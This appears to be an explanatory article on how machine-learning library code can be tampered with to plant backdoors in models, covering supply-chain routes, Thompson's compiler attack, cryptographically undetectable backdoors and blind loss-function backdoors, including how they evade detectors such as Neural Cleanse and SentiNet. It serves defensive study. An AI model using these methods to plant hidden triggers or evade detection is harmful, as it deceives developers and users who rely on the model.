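# Machine-learning software libraries as an attack surface: how library code can weaken or alter a model

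## What a deep-learning library does and where its code can change a model

A deep-learning library is a collection of reusable code for building, training and running neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives useful outputs, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Most developers install a framework, which is a library large enough to cover the whole job, and call its functions from a short program instead of writing this code themselves. The two best-known frameworks are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and TensorFlow, which began at Google. Both are open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes to it.

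Frameworks also need other people's packages. PyTorch calls mathematical routines from Intel and NVIDIA, and much of the field relies on NumPy, a library for arrays of numbers. A package that another package needs is called a dependency. If only another dependency needs it, it is a transitive dependency. Developers can train a network by writing a few lines of code that use these packages, "often without understanding in detail how any of it works", as Lohn observed in *Poison in the Well* (2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Anyone who alters a package's code can reach every program that depends on it. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they obtain from someone else.

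### From a picture file to a prediction

Suppose a developer wants a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs in photographs, and uses PyTorch to make it.

The program first prepares the picture for the network, a stage called preprocessing. A decoder, often from Pillow, a general imaging library with its own maintainers, or torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, turns the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A resizing function then shrinks the grid to the size the network expects. The image classifier Inception takes pictures of exactly 299 by 299 pixels, so a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is reduced from 12 million pixels to 89,401, or about one for every 134. A flaw in a decoder can let a specially made picture run code on the computer, and a careless resizing method lets an attacker make a photograph that shrinks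 into a different picture.

Next the developer chooses an architecture, the code that fixes which operations the network performs and in what order, before any training. A typical layer computes

a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the numbers from the previous layer, W_i and b_i are weights, and φ is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. PyTorch supplies the layers and torchvision supplies complete architectures. Many developers instead copy a file from a researcher's public repository, and then the author may be a single student. A change to this code could add a side path that looks for a certain pattern in the picture and, on finding it, raises the score of one class. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the list of operations alone, so the side path would still be there after retraining.

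The framework draws the weights' starting values at random. The random-number code changes like any other part of the library. In its September announcement of version 2.14, for example, PyTorch (2026) credits an engineer at Meta with giving Python programs access to more of the generator's internal state. Anyone who could choose the random numbers would decide where training starts, and might plant a pattern that survives training.

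Training then needs a measure of error, the loss. Say the network looks at a stop sign and gives the class "stop" a score of 2 and the class "speed limit" a score of 0. The framework converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula, e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 for "stop" and 0.12 for "speed limit". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here −ln 0.88 = 0.13. Had the picture shown a speed-limit sign, the loss would have been 2.13. Altered loss code could add a second term:

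total loss = loss(picture, true class) + λ · loss(picture with a secret mark, attacker's class)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. If the marked stop sign gets the same scores as the plain one, the attacker's class is "speed limit" and λ is 1, the total is 0.13 + 2.13, or about 2.25 before rounding. Training lowers the total, so the network would learn the road signs and the secret mark together. The developer's own program would look the same as before.

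To lower the loss, the framework works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This number is the gradient, and the part of PyTorch that computes it is autograd. Another component, the optimiser, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of −0.24 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × (−0.24) = 0.524. The library repeats this step for millions of weights and many thousands of pictures. Changing the first minus sign to a plus would make training increase the loss instead of reducing it. In version 2.14 of PyTorch, a contributor from Red Hat, a software company, gave one of the optimisers an option to do this, for people who want to maximise a quantity. An attacker with access to this code could change the gradient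 for chosen pictures, or write chosen values straight into the weights.

When training ends, the framework saves the weights to a file. PyTorch's own format is a zip archive that uses pickle, Python's general method for storing program objects. Tampered saving code could write different weights from the ones the developer just tested.

Many developers then run the model through a deep-learning compiler, a program that translates a trained model into fast code for particular hardware. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, merges and reorders operations, and PyTorch 2.14 turned on one kind of reordering by default. PyTorch announced faster execution "without any code changes from users", which means that an ordinary update can change how a model computes its answers while the user's own files stay the same. An attacker who altered the compiler could make it produce a program whose answers differ from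 those of the model the developer tested.

Anyone who uses the classifier has to load the file. Loading it involves deserialisation, which rebuilds program objects from a stored file. A pickle file contains instructions for doing this, and an attacker can write instructions that run code of their choice as soon as someone loads the file. PyTorch's loading function has a "weights only" mode that restricts what a file can do, and version 2.14 extended the mode to objects that the machines in a training cluster send one another.

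The last step is prediction. A new photograph passes through the same kind of decoder and resizing function, the network computes its scores, and the program reports the class with the highest one. Much of the arithmetic takes place in Intel's MKL or NVIDIA's cuDNN, the outside libraries that PyTorch calls for speed. An attacker could add a condition to the code used in this step, such as one that swaps the scores if certain pixels are yellow. This would change the answer without changing the weights, and the attacker would not need access to the training.

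### Two kinds of harm

A change in this code can give an attacker control of the computer. Library code normally runs with the permissions of the person who started the program, so it can read that person's files, copy passwords or install more software. This harm is not specific to machine learning, since a tampered library for drawing charts could do the same.

The other harm is an altered model. The computer works normally, but the classifier's outputs change. The classifier may become less accurate, which testing would usually show. A backdoor is more worrying. It is hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output on special inputs while leaving it normal on ordinary ones. The feature that activates the backdoor, such as a sticker on a sign, is called the trigger. Code poisoning means changing the code that trains or runs a model, rather than its data or weights,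 to alter the model's behaviour.

The two harms leave different traces. Code that steals passwords has to open files and send data over the network, and security software can watch for both. A poisoned loss function does arithmetic, as a normal one does, so this monitoring is unlikely to catch it. One attack can do both harms, since an attacker who controls the computer can also rewrite the weights on it. But an incident in which a machine-learning package stole passwords is evidence only that attackers can reach these developers through their packages, not that anyone altered a model.

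### Four routes into the code

Dangerous code most often enters a library by accident. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, whether accidental or deliberate, and large programs always contain some. An accidental flaw in a dependency affects all software built on it. Lohn cites a flaw in NumPy, reported in 2019, that let attackers run code of their choice.

A malicious contribution is a deliberately harmful change that someone submits through the project's normal channels or makes after gaining the project's trust. Lohn gives an example from outside machine learning, the Event-Stream library, which had two million downloads a week. The volunteer who wrote it grew tired of it and passed it to another volunteer, who added code to steal Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet.

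With a hijacked release, the attacker takes over the channel through which users receive the package. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a Python library for secure connections, and altered the library so that it sent out users' secret keys. Attackers can also use this channel without stealing anything, by publishing a lookalike package whose name is close to that of a popular one. Lohn counts at least 40 such cases between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the public index from which Python's installer fetches packages. Reviewers may find a malicious contribution in a project's public source code, but even a careful reading of that source would miss code that appears only in a hijacked release.

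Finally, developers can introduce the harm themselves, even when the framework is sound. They may copy a model architecture from a stranger's repository, or open a downloaded model file that uses pickle's instructions to run malicious code.

### Poisoned code and poisoned data

Most research on backdoors has concerned training data. *BadNets*, which Gu, Liu and colleagues first presented in 2017, describes a road-sign classifier that was backdoored by mixing marked, wrongly labelled pictures into its training set. It classified more than 90% of stop signs with a yellow Post-it note as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker in the paper is either an outside company that trains the network for the user or someone who publishes a ready-trained model. The paper rules out building the backdoor as a small extra network beside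 the main one, because the user specifies the architecture and would easily notice the addition. Poisoned library code can affect even a user who trains at home on clean, carefully checked pictures, because it runs on the user's own machine. It may also include the code that builds the architecture, in which case specifying the architecture no longer prevents the attacker from changing it.

### The argument of *Poison in the Well*

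Herpig (2020) raised the wider concern about shared components in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*. He defined the machine-learning supply chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware needed to develop a model. He noted that conventional software also depends on developer tools and libraries, and considered only the data pipeline and the specialised hardware to be new.

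Lohn described libraries as one of three resources that machine-learning developers share, along with datasets and pretrained models. He wrote that sharing had made progress fast and cheap but had also led developers to trust what they download. He gave the example of Google Translate, where engineers found in 2016 that a neural network would let them replace 500,000 lines of code with 500. Those 500 lines depended on TensorFlow, which Lohn put at 2.5 million lines, or 5,000 lines of library code for each line of the application. Thousands of people around the world contribute to such tools, and he thought it "virtually impossible" for a developer to find out who had shaped all the components of a system. He added that libraries often failed to check downloaded models and datasets against a digital fingerprint, a precaution he called standard in other fields.

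His figures are now out of date. The table lists them beside later counts from Open Hub's *Managed Projects* listing, which measures source code; Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow* entry in a catalogue of open-source projects; and pepy.tech's *torch* page, which tracks PyPI downloads.

| Measure | Lohn, 2021 | Later count | Source of later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in TensorFlow | 2.5 million | 4.38 million (undated) | Open Hub |
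| TensorFlow downloads a month | 4.0 million | 21.8 million (about 2025) | Ecosyste.ms |
| PyTorch downloads a month | 15,798 | 86.8 million (mid-2026) | pepy.tech |

The PyTorch row does not show growth from 15,798, because Lohn's number is probably for "pytorch", a separate and nearly abandoned package on PyPI. The framework's own package is called "torch". The "pytorch" package still had only 178,752 downloads in a month of mid-2026, almost all of one old version, according to pepy.tech's *pytorch* page. Even for "torch", the totals are rough. PyPI Stats' *torch* page gives 57.1 million for a month in spring 2026, and both services count downloads by automated systems that fetch the package again each time they test a program. The totals are therefore a better measure of how heavily the world relies on a package than of how many people use it.

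Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch* repository entry lists 4,651 people or accounts with changes in PyTorch, 996 of them active in the latest year it covers (counts from about 2025). Of the total, 1,468 used addresses at Facebook or Meta, though one person may appear under both, and others used addresses at Intel, Microsoft, AMD, NVIDIA and Google. The figure for TensorFlow is 4,101, but more than a quarter of its recorded changes are credited to the collective name "A. Unique TensorFlower", which does not identify an individual author. PyTorch also changes quickly, with 2,995 changes from 487 contributors in version 2.14 alone.

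These numbers show that there is opportunity to attack a model through library code, but they probably overstate it. A single classifier uses a small part of a framework's code, and not everyone who has contributed to PyTorch can change it unaided. The project names seven maintainers, and a newcomer's proposal needs approval from someone with the right to accept it. The protection this gives depends on whether a reviewer would recognise a harmful change in a loss function or a compiler.

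Lohn wrote that it was difficult to know exactly how serious the risks were. His examples of deliberate code tampering come from conventional software, and he reports only accidental flaws and insecure image processing in machine-learning libraries. The two questions to answer are therefore whether a change in library code can alter a model without anyone noticing, and whether this has ever happened outside a laboratory.

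## What theory says about finding hidden changes

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described a backdoor that cannot be found by reading source code, the obvious way to check a library. Thompson had come across the idea in an Air Force security review of the Multics operating system.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Thompson's example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write and read into a binary, the file of instructions a computer runs. The compiler was for the language C and was itself written in C, so programmers compiled each new version with the previous one.

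Thompson started with two harmless tricks. One is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, including any amount of extra code it carries. The other shows how a fact can survive in a binary after someone has deleted it from the source. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical tab, character number 11. The old compiler cannot translate this name, so the new source has to give the number 11. Once the new compiler has been built and installed, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". Every later version will still translate the name correctly, although the number no longer appears anywhere in the source.

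The attack combines the two tricks. Thompson added code to the compiler that checks whether it is compiling "login", the Unix program that asks for passwords, and if so makes the compiled program also accept a password Thompson knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so he added a second check that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces of code into the output. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and deleted the additions from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with that binary got another compiler with the backdoor.

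Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's trial at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010) wrote in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected it. An informal page of notes, *Trusting Trust*, describes a colleague who noticed that the binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, the colleague found the clue in the binary, not in the source.

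Machine-learning frameworks have the same gap between source and binary. Much of PyTorch is written in C++, and most users install a package that someone else compiled. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) treats Thompson's compiler as a forerunner of attacks in which a deep-learning compiler adds a backdoor to a neural network.

### Wheeler's test with a second compiler

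Thompson's attack works because the victim has only one compiler. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, brings in another. He credits the idea to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer, and it is also the subject of his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Call the suspect compiler A and the second compiler T. The tester has the source code that supposedly produced A, and proceeds as follows:

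1. Compile the source with A. The result should match A bit for bit. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor would also pass, so this only confirms that A can reproduce itself.
2. Compile the source with T, and call the result B. Its bits will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should behave as A does.
3. Compile the source with B. If B behaves as A should, the output will match A bit for bit.

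A never runs in steps 2 and 3, so a backdoor in A cannot affect the result. If the final output differs from A, either A contains something that is not in the source or one of the method's assumptions is false.

Wheeler lists four assumptions. The tester must trust T and the computers used for the test, though T may contain malicious code if that code does not react to this source in the same way as A's would. T must give the source the same meaning as A does. The settings that affect the output must be the same. The compiler must also be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output. Even a date stamp in the file can spoil the comparison. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using the much larger GCC as T.

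Matching files show only that the binary was built from the source. A poisoned loss function in a framework's public source code would pass the test, so someone would still have to read the code and recognise the harm.

The method is also hard to apply to a trained model. A developer could train the same network with PyTorch and with TensorFlow and compare the weights, but the weights would differ even if neither library had been tampered with. The two frameworks draw different random starting values and round numbers differently, and training magnifies small differences. Unlike a compiler, which has one right output for a given source file, training can produce many acceptable sets of weights from the same data.

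### The specification problem

The difficulty goes beyond random numbers. A sorting routine has a correct output for every input. Given 3, 1, 2, it must return 1, 2, 3. A tester can check any answer by confirming that it contains the same numbers as the input in ascending order, and a single wrong answer proves a fault.

Nobody can write down a comparable rule for which grids of pixels show a stop sign, so developers judge a classifier by its average accuracy on a sample of labelled pictures. If they accept 95% accuracy on 10,000 test pictures, they accept 500 mistakes without specifying which pictures the classifier may get wrong, and they set no requirement for pictures outside the sample.

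*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor that gets any application approved by changing the last digits of the requested amount, then sell access to applicants. The bank can easily measure accuracy on past applications, but this test would miss the backdoor because applications with the right digits are so rare among ordinary ones.

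Many different functions meet whatever error rate a user will tolerate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as a procedure that picks one of these functions for the attacker's benefit.

Most functions in a library have a specification. A loss function, for example, follows a known formula, so a developer can compare its output with the formula's result. This comparison can reveal harmful code only if that code runs during the test. An attacker could make it run only under conditions that a short test is unlikely to create, such as after several hours of training.

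### How often a test would hit a trigger by chance

Suppose the hidden code looks at four pixels of a greyscale picture and changes the answer only if each has one particular brightness out of 256. A picture of random pixels will activate it with probability

(1/256)⁴ = 1/4,294,967,296

or 1 in 4.29 billion. A million random tests can expect 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 = 0.00023 hits. The tester would need about 3 billion tests for an even chance of one hit. With colour pictures, where each pixel has three such values, the probability falls to 1 in 2⁹⁶, or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸.

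Real photographs have patterns that random pixels lack, and these can help either the defender or the attacker. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and overexposed skies are pure white. If the trigger is four white pixels in the top corner and 1 photograph in 200 has them, a million photographs will activate it about 5,000 times. A careful attacker would choose values that almost never occur together, such as very dark and very bright pixels side by side in a fixed order. Ordinary photographs might then activate the trigger less often than random pixels do.

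A tester can also search for the trigger systematically instead of trying inputs at random. If each correct pixel moves the classifier's score a little towards the attacker's class, the tester can change one pixel at a time and watch the score. In a greyscale picture of 299 by 299 pixels, this takes at most 89,401 × 256, or about 23 million, tries, and far fewer if the tester can calculate which changes move the score most. Methods of this kind are known as trigger inversion, and their measured success varies. They get more information from the scores when training has put the backdoor into the weights, because a network's scores usually change gradually. Code that requires all four values at once gives no partial clue in the output, but anyone who reads the code can see the values.

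### Backdoors that rest on cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether an attacker could defeat every practical search, including one by someone who reads the code. Their attacker trains a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer.

They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from one that honest training would produce. Let D be a program that inspects a model and either flags it or does not. For every such program that runs in a reasonable time, they require that

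|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags an honest model)| is negligible

"Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that serves as a key length. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². A detector that flags 10% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 10% of backdoored ones. The definition does not rule out detection by someone with unlimited computing time.

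The strength of the guarantee depends on what D can access. With black-box access, D can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access gives D the complete model, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes the training data as well.

The black-box result starts with a simple checksum. The hidden code divides the numbers in an input into n groups and checks the count of non-negative numbers in each group against a secret list, which specifies whether the count must be odd or even. A given input passes all n checks with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for n = 32 is 1 in 4.29 billion, the same as in the four-pixel example. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most n numbers. But anyone who reads the code can find the secret list and use the backdoor too.

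A digital signature removes this weakness. The method uses a pair of keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but the public key does not help anyone to forge one. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature:

- if the signature is valid, give the answer that the message asks for;
- otherwise, give the original model's answer.

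In a picture, the attacker could put the signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where a change is invisible. A signature of 512 bits, a common length, would need only 512 of the 89,401 pixels in a 299 by 299 greyscale picture. Resizing would normally scramble these bits, so the attacker would need to allow for preprocessing. According to the paper, error-correcting codes can make the signature less fragile.

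Finding an input on which the two models differ is now as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who has read the code and seen other inputs that activated the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption. The guarantee is only black-box, because a person who examines the model may well notice that it contains a signature checker.

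**The white-box result.** To hide the backdoor from someone with the full model, the authors turned to a simpler kind of network, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and computes

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. The program draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly, on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden direction in it. Adding the secret key to x then moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If two features are 0.8 and −0.3 and their weights are 1 and 2, the sum is 0.2 and the answer is positive. After the reversal the sum is −0.2 and the answer is negative.

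Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Other researchers have shown that this is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Newer encryption standards also depend on these lattice problems. The paper gives a similar construction for one-layer networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, under a different hardness assumption. This kind of backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker's change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

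*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. These networks are far from modern image classifiers. The paper adds that a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also tries to bring these ideas to pre-trained image classifiers.

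Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a more serious objection. The 2022 paper did not examine what an outsider could do without the key. They report that for the random Fourier network, an outsider can efficiently do better than the attacker who holds the key, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

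Their own construction does give such power in networks with many layers. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the first layer's random numbers so that multiplying each row by z, entry by entry, and adding the results gives nearly zero. With z = (1, −1, 1), a row of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.41 gives 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.41 = 0.01. Adding z to an input then barely changes what the later layers receive, so the network produces almost the same output for two different inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an outsider cannot efficiently find such a pair.

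Even unlimited computing time would not reliably expose this backdoor, because the altered random numbers have nearly the same distribution as unaltered ones. If the first layer reduces n inputs to m outputs, the two distributions differ by about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a reduction from 10,000 to 100, that is 0.1. The proof also requires that training never changes the first layer, that inputs are whole numbers, and that later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Most image classifiers train their first layer, so they do not meet these conditions.

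### When a tampered library can play the trainer

In these papers, the attacker trains the model, hands it over and keeps the key. An attacker who tampers with a library is not present when the victim trains the model, so the library code has to make the hidden change without the attacker's help.

The signature backdoor is well suited to an attack through a library. It can be added to any classifier without the training data, and the library needs to contain only the public key. Someone reading the code could find the signature check but could not activate the backdoor without the private key. The attacker must control either the code that builds and saves the model or the code that makes predictions. If the check is in the prediction code, examining every weight in the model will not reveal it.

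Attacks through random numbers are harder to carry out through a library. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) stresses that the attacker needs to tamper only with the random number generator, which is library code, and notes that cryptographers found a backdoor in a standardised generator, Dual EC DRBG. But its theorem covers an auditor who sees the model, the data and the random numbers, not the program that drew the numbers. In a library, that program would have to contain the secret, or create one on the victim's computer and send it out. Someone could find the secret by reading the code, or notice it being sent. A developer could also repeat the draw with a clean copy of the library, since these generators give the same numbers whenever they start from the same seed. The attack is therefore best hidden in a compiled release that does not match its source,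 the problem that Wheeler's method addresses.

A library could instead plant a backdoor by showing the network marked pictures with the wrong class, as the altered loss function in the road-sign example does. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor which enters training only through such mislabelled examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If training can learn the attacker's rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many of them can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

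Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The result assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an unsuspecting developer will not have. It also excludes attackers who control the training randomness or write to the weights directly. A tampered library can do both, so it gives an attacker options that poisoned data alone does not.

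### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered several defences that do not depend on detection. One is for a user to demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the user could supply, for instance, and producing it takes much more computation than the training itself.

Further training is a less promising way to remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that ordinary further training cannot change. A developer would probably notice that such a network could not learn anything new, but the paper also reports that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training.

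Another defence is smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of the input with random noise added and averages the answers. This cancels a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use larger changes, and adding more noise to counter them makes the model less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* adds that smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs close to the given one, but a malicious trainer can make it wrong about all of them.

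Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose sending the model questions that the attacker could not have prepared for. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Their first example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 48 safely, the user picks a random number, say 90, and asks for 37 + 90, which gives 27, and for 48 − 90, which gives 58. The user then asks for 27 + 58 and gets 85, the correct sum. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

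The same approach works on a model if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. When they are close to a linear function, the user can query the model at random points that lie on a straight line with the input and use its answers to work out the answer for the input. This needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input, but small errors in the model's answers do grow with it. Similar results hold for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

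The defence assumes nothing about the attacker's model except its average accuracy, which the user can measure. But it assumes that the user knows what kind of pattern the true answers follow, and nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs follow any of the patterns these proofs cover. The defence is also a program, so a user who suspects a library would have to run the defence on software that does not depend on that library.

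## Experiments that alter the training code

In the road-sign example, a second term in the loss taught a classifier to react to a secret mark. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) built an attack of this kind and tested it on standard image classifiers. They call it blind because the attacker changes one piece of code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

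### A backdoor in the loss function

The attacker knows the task, roughly what the pictures look like and which architectures a developer is likely to choose. The optimiser, the learning rate and the architecture stay as they were. Only the code that computes the loss changes, but in many libraries this code can use the model, the labels and the current batch, which is the small group of pictures that the network processes before each update of its weights. For each batch, the altered code does the following:

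1. It computes the ordinary loss.
2. It copies some of the pictures, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label.
3. It runs the copies through the network and computes a second loss for them.
4. It returns a weighted sum to the training program.

total loss = α₀ · main loss + α₁ · backdoor loss + α₂ · evasion loss

An optional evasion loss trains the model to avoid detection by a particular method. The triggered pictures exist only in memory during training, so someone inspecting the dataset would find nothing wrong.

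The coefficients α are hard to choose. If α₁ is too small, the network never learns the trigger, and if it is too large, accuracy on ordinary pictures falls and the developer may notice. Unlike an attacker who trains the model, a blind attacker cannot try several values, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an existing method that calculates the coefficients during training from the gradients of the separate losses.

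With two losses, MGDA picks the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient, α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₂, as short as possible. Suppose a network has only two weights, the main loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the backdoor loss has the gradient (0, 2). The squared length of the combination is α² + 4(1 − α)². It is smallest where its derivative, 2α − 8(1 − α), equals zero, which gives α = 0.8. The coefficients are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined gradient is

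0.8 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4)

At a learning rate of 0.1, the optimiser moves the weights by (−0.08, −0.04). This lowers the main loss by about 1 × 0.08 = 0.08 and the backdoor loss by about 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. Coefficients of 0.5 each would have lowered the main loss by 0.05 and the backdoor loss by 0.2.

The method matters more when the two losses conflict. If the gradients are (1, 0) for the main loss and (−2, 1) for the other, equal coefficients of 0.5 give (−0.5, 0.5), and a gradient descent step using that combination raises the main loss. MGDA sets the coefficients to 0.7 and 0.3, which gives (0.1, 0.3) and lowers both losses slightly.

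However, MGDA's measured advantage is modest. According to the paper's text, MGDA improved accuracy on ordinary pictures by at least 3% over fixed coefficients in an experiment with handwritten digits. But the accompanying figures are 96.0% with MGDA and 94.5% with equal fixed coefficients, a gap of about 1.6 points before rounding. Training with the fixed coefficients also planted both backdoors in that experiment, with success rates of 93% and 94%. An attacker using a simple trigger could probably plant a backdoor without MGDA.

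The extra calculations slow training and use more memory. To limit this, the altered code can wait until the loss has almost stopped falling, or attack only some batches. A developer who knows exactly how long training should take might still notice, but the time also varies with hardware and batch size.

### Results on image classifiers

Most of the image experiments used ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet18, a common 18-layer architecture. The attack made the network label any picture with the trigger as "hen". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov either trained the network from scratch or fine-tuned it, which means they continued training an already trained network. In the table, clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary pictures, and backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered pictures given the attacker's intended label. Each cell gives the figure without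 the attack and then with it.

| Dataset and model | Trigger | Attacker's answer | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 fine-tuned | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
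| ImageNet, ResNet18 fine-tuned | Toy Android figure | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| MultiMNIST, small network | Pixel pattern | Sum of the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% |
| MultiMNIST, small network | Another pixel pattern | Product of the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| PIPA, ResNet18 fine-tuned | One pixel switched off | Identity of a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason for suspicion.

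An attacker could place the toy figure in front of a camera without touching the digital picture. During training, the altered code just painted green and yellow rectangles on the photographs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tested the model on photographs of a real toy at a zoo, though they do not say how many they took.

MultiMNIST consists of pairs of handwritten digits that the model reads as two-digit numbers. One trigger made the model read 73 as 10, the sum of its digits, and the other made it read 73 as 21, their product. In a system that reads cheques, such a trigger would change the amount.

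The PIPA model counted the faces in a photograph, but when the trigger was present, its output showed which of four chosen people was in the picture. This backdoor needs more information than the others, because the altered code must identify who is in each training photograph. It would have to read the names from the file's metadata or run its own face-recognition model.

In one text experiment, the backdoor needed no special change to the input. A film-review classifier learned to rate reviews as positive if they mentioned the director Ed Wood, and did so 98% of the time. Anyone who mentioned him would trigger the backdoor without knowing it.

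### Defences against the attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the nine-pixel backdoor against one example from each of three groups of defences.

Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give every picture the same label, and treats an unusually small patch as evidence of a backdoor. The altered loss code ran the same search during training and taught the network to answer correctly on the patches it found. Neural Cleanse then found a larger patch in the backdoored model than in a clean one. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

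SentiNet finds the part of a picture that most affects the model's answer and pastes it into other pictures to see whether the model gives the same answer. Adding an evasion loss that penalised the network for concentrating on the trigger stopped SentiNet from picking it out and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points.

Gradient shaping adds noise and limits how far any one training example can move the weights. It works against poisoned data because poisoned examples are usually rare, and the settings in this experiment were strong enough to stop an attack that poisoned 1% of the training set. The altered loss puts triggered pictures into every batch, so they are not rare, and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time with no loss of clean accuracy.

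These results are weaker than the paper's claim that a blind attack can evade "any known defense". The attacker has to guess which detector the developer will use and write code to evade it beforehand. The experiments date from 2020, so they do not cover later detectors. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov pointed out that developers who train their own model on trusted pictures have little reason to run a backdoor detector.

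The paper's own proposed defence is to check the computational graph, the record of operations that a framework keeps during training to compute gradients. An extra pass for triggered pictures adds a branch to this graph. An expert would build the correct graph once, check it and sign it, and the training program would compare the actual graph with the signed one at every step. Occasional checks would not be enough, because the attack can succeed by altering a few steps. The paper shows how the normal and backdoored graphs of ResNet18 differ, but does not report a detection rate or the computational overhead.

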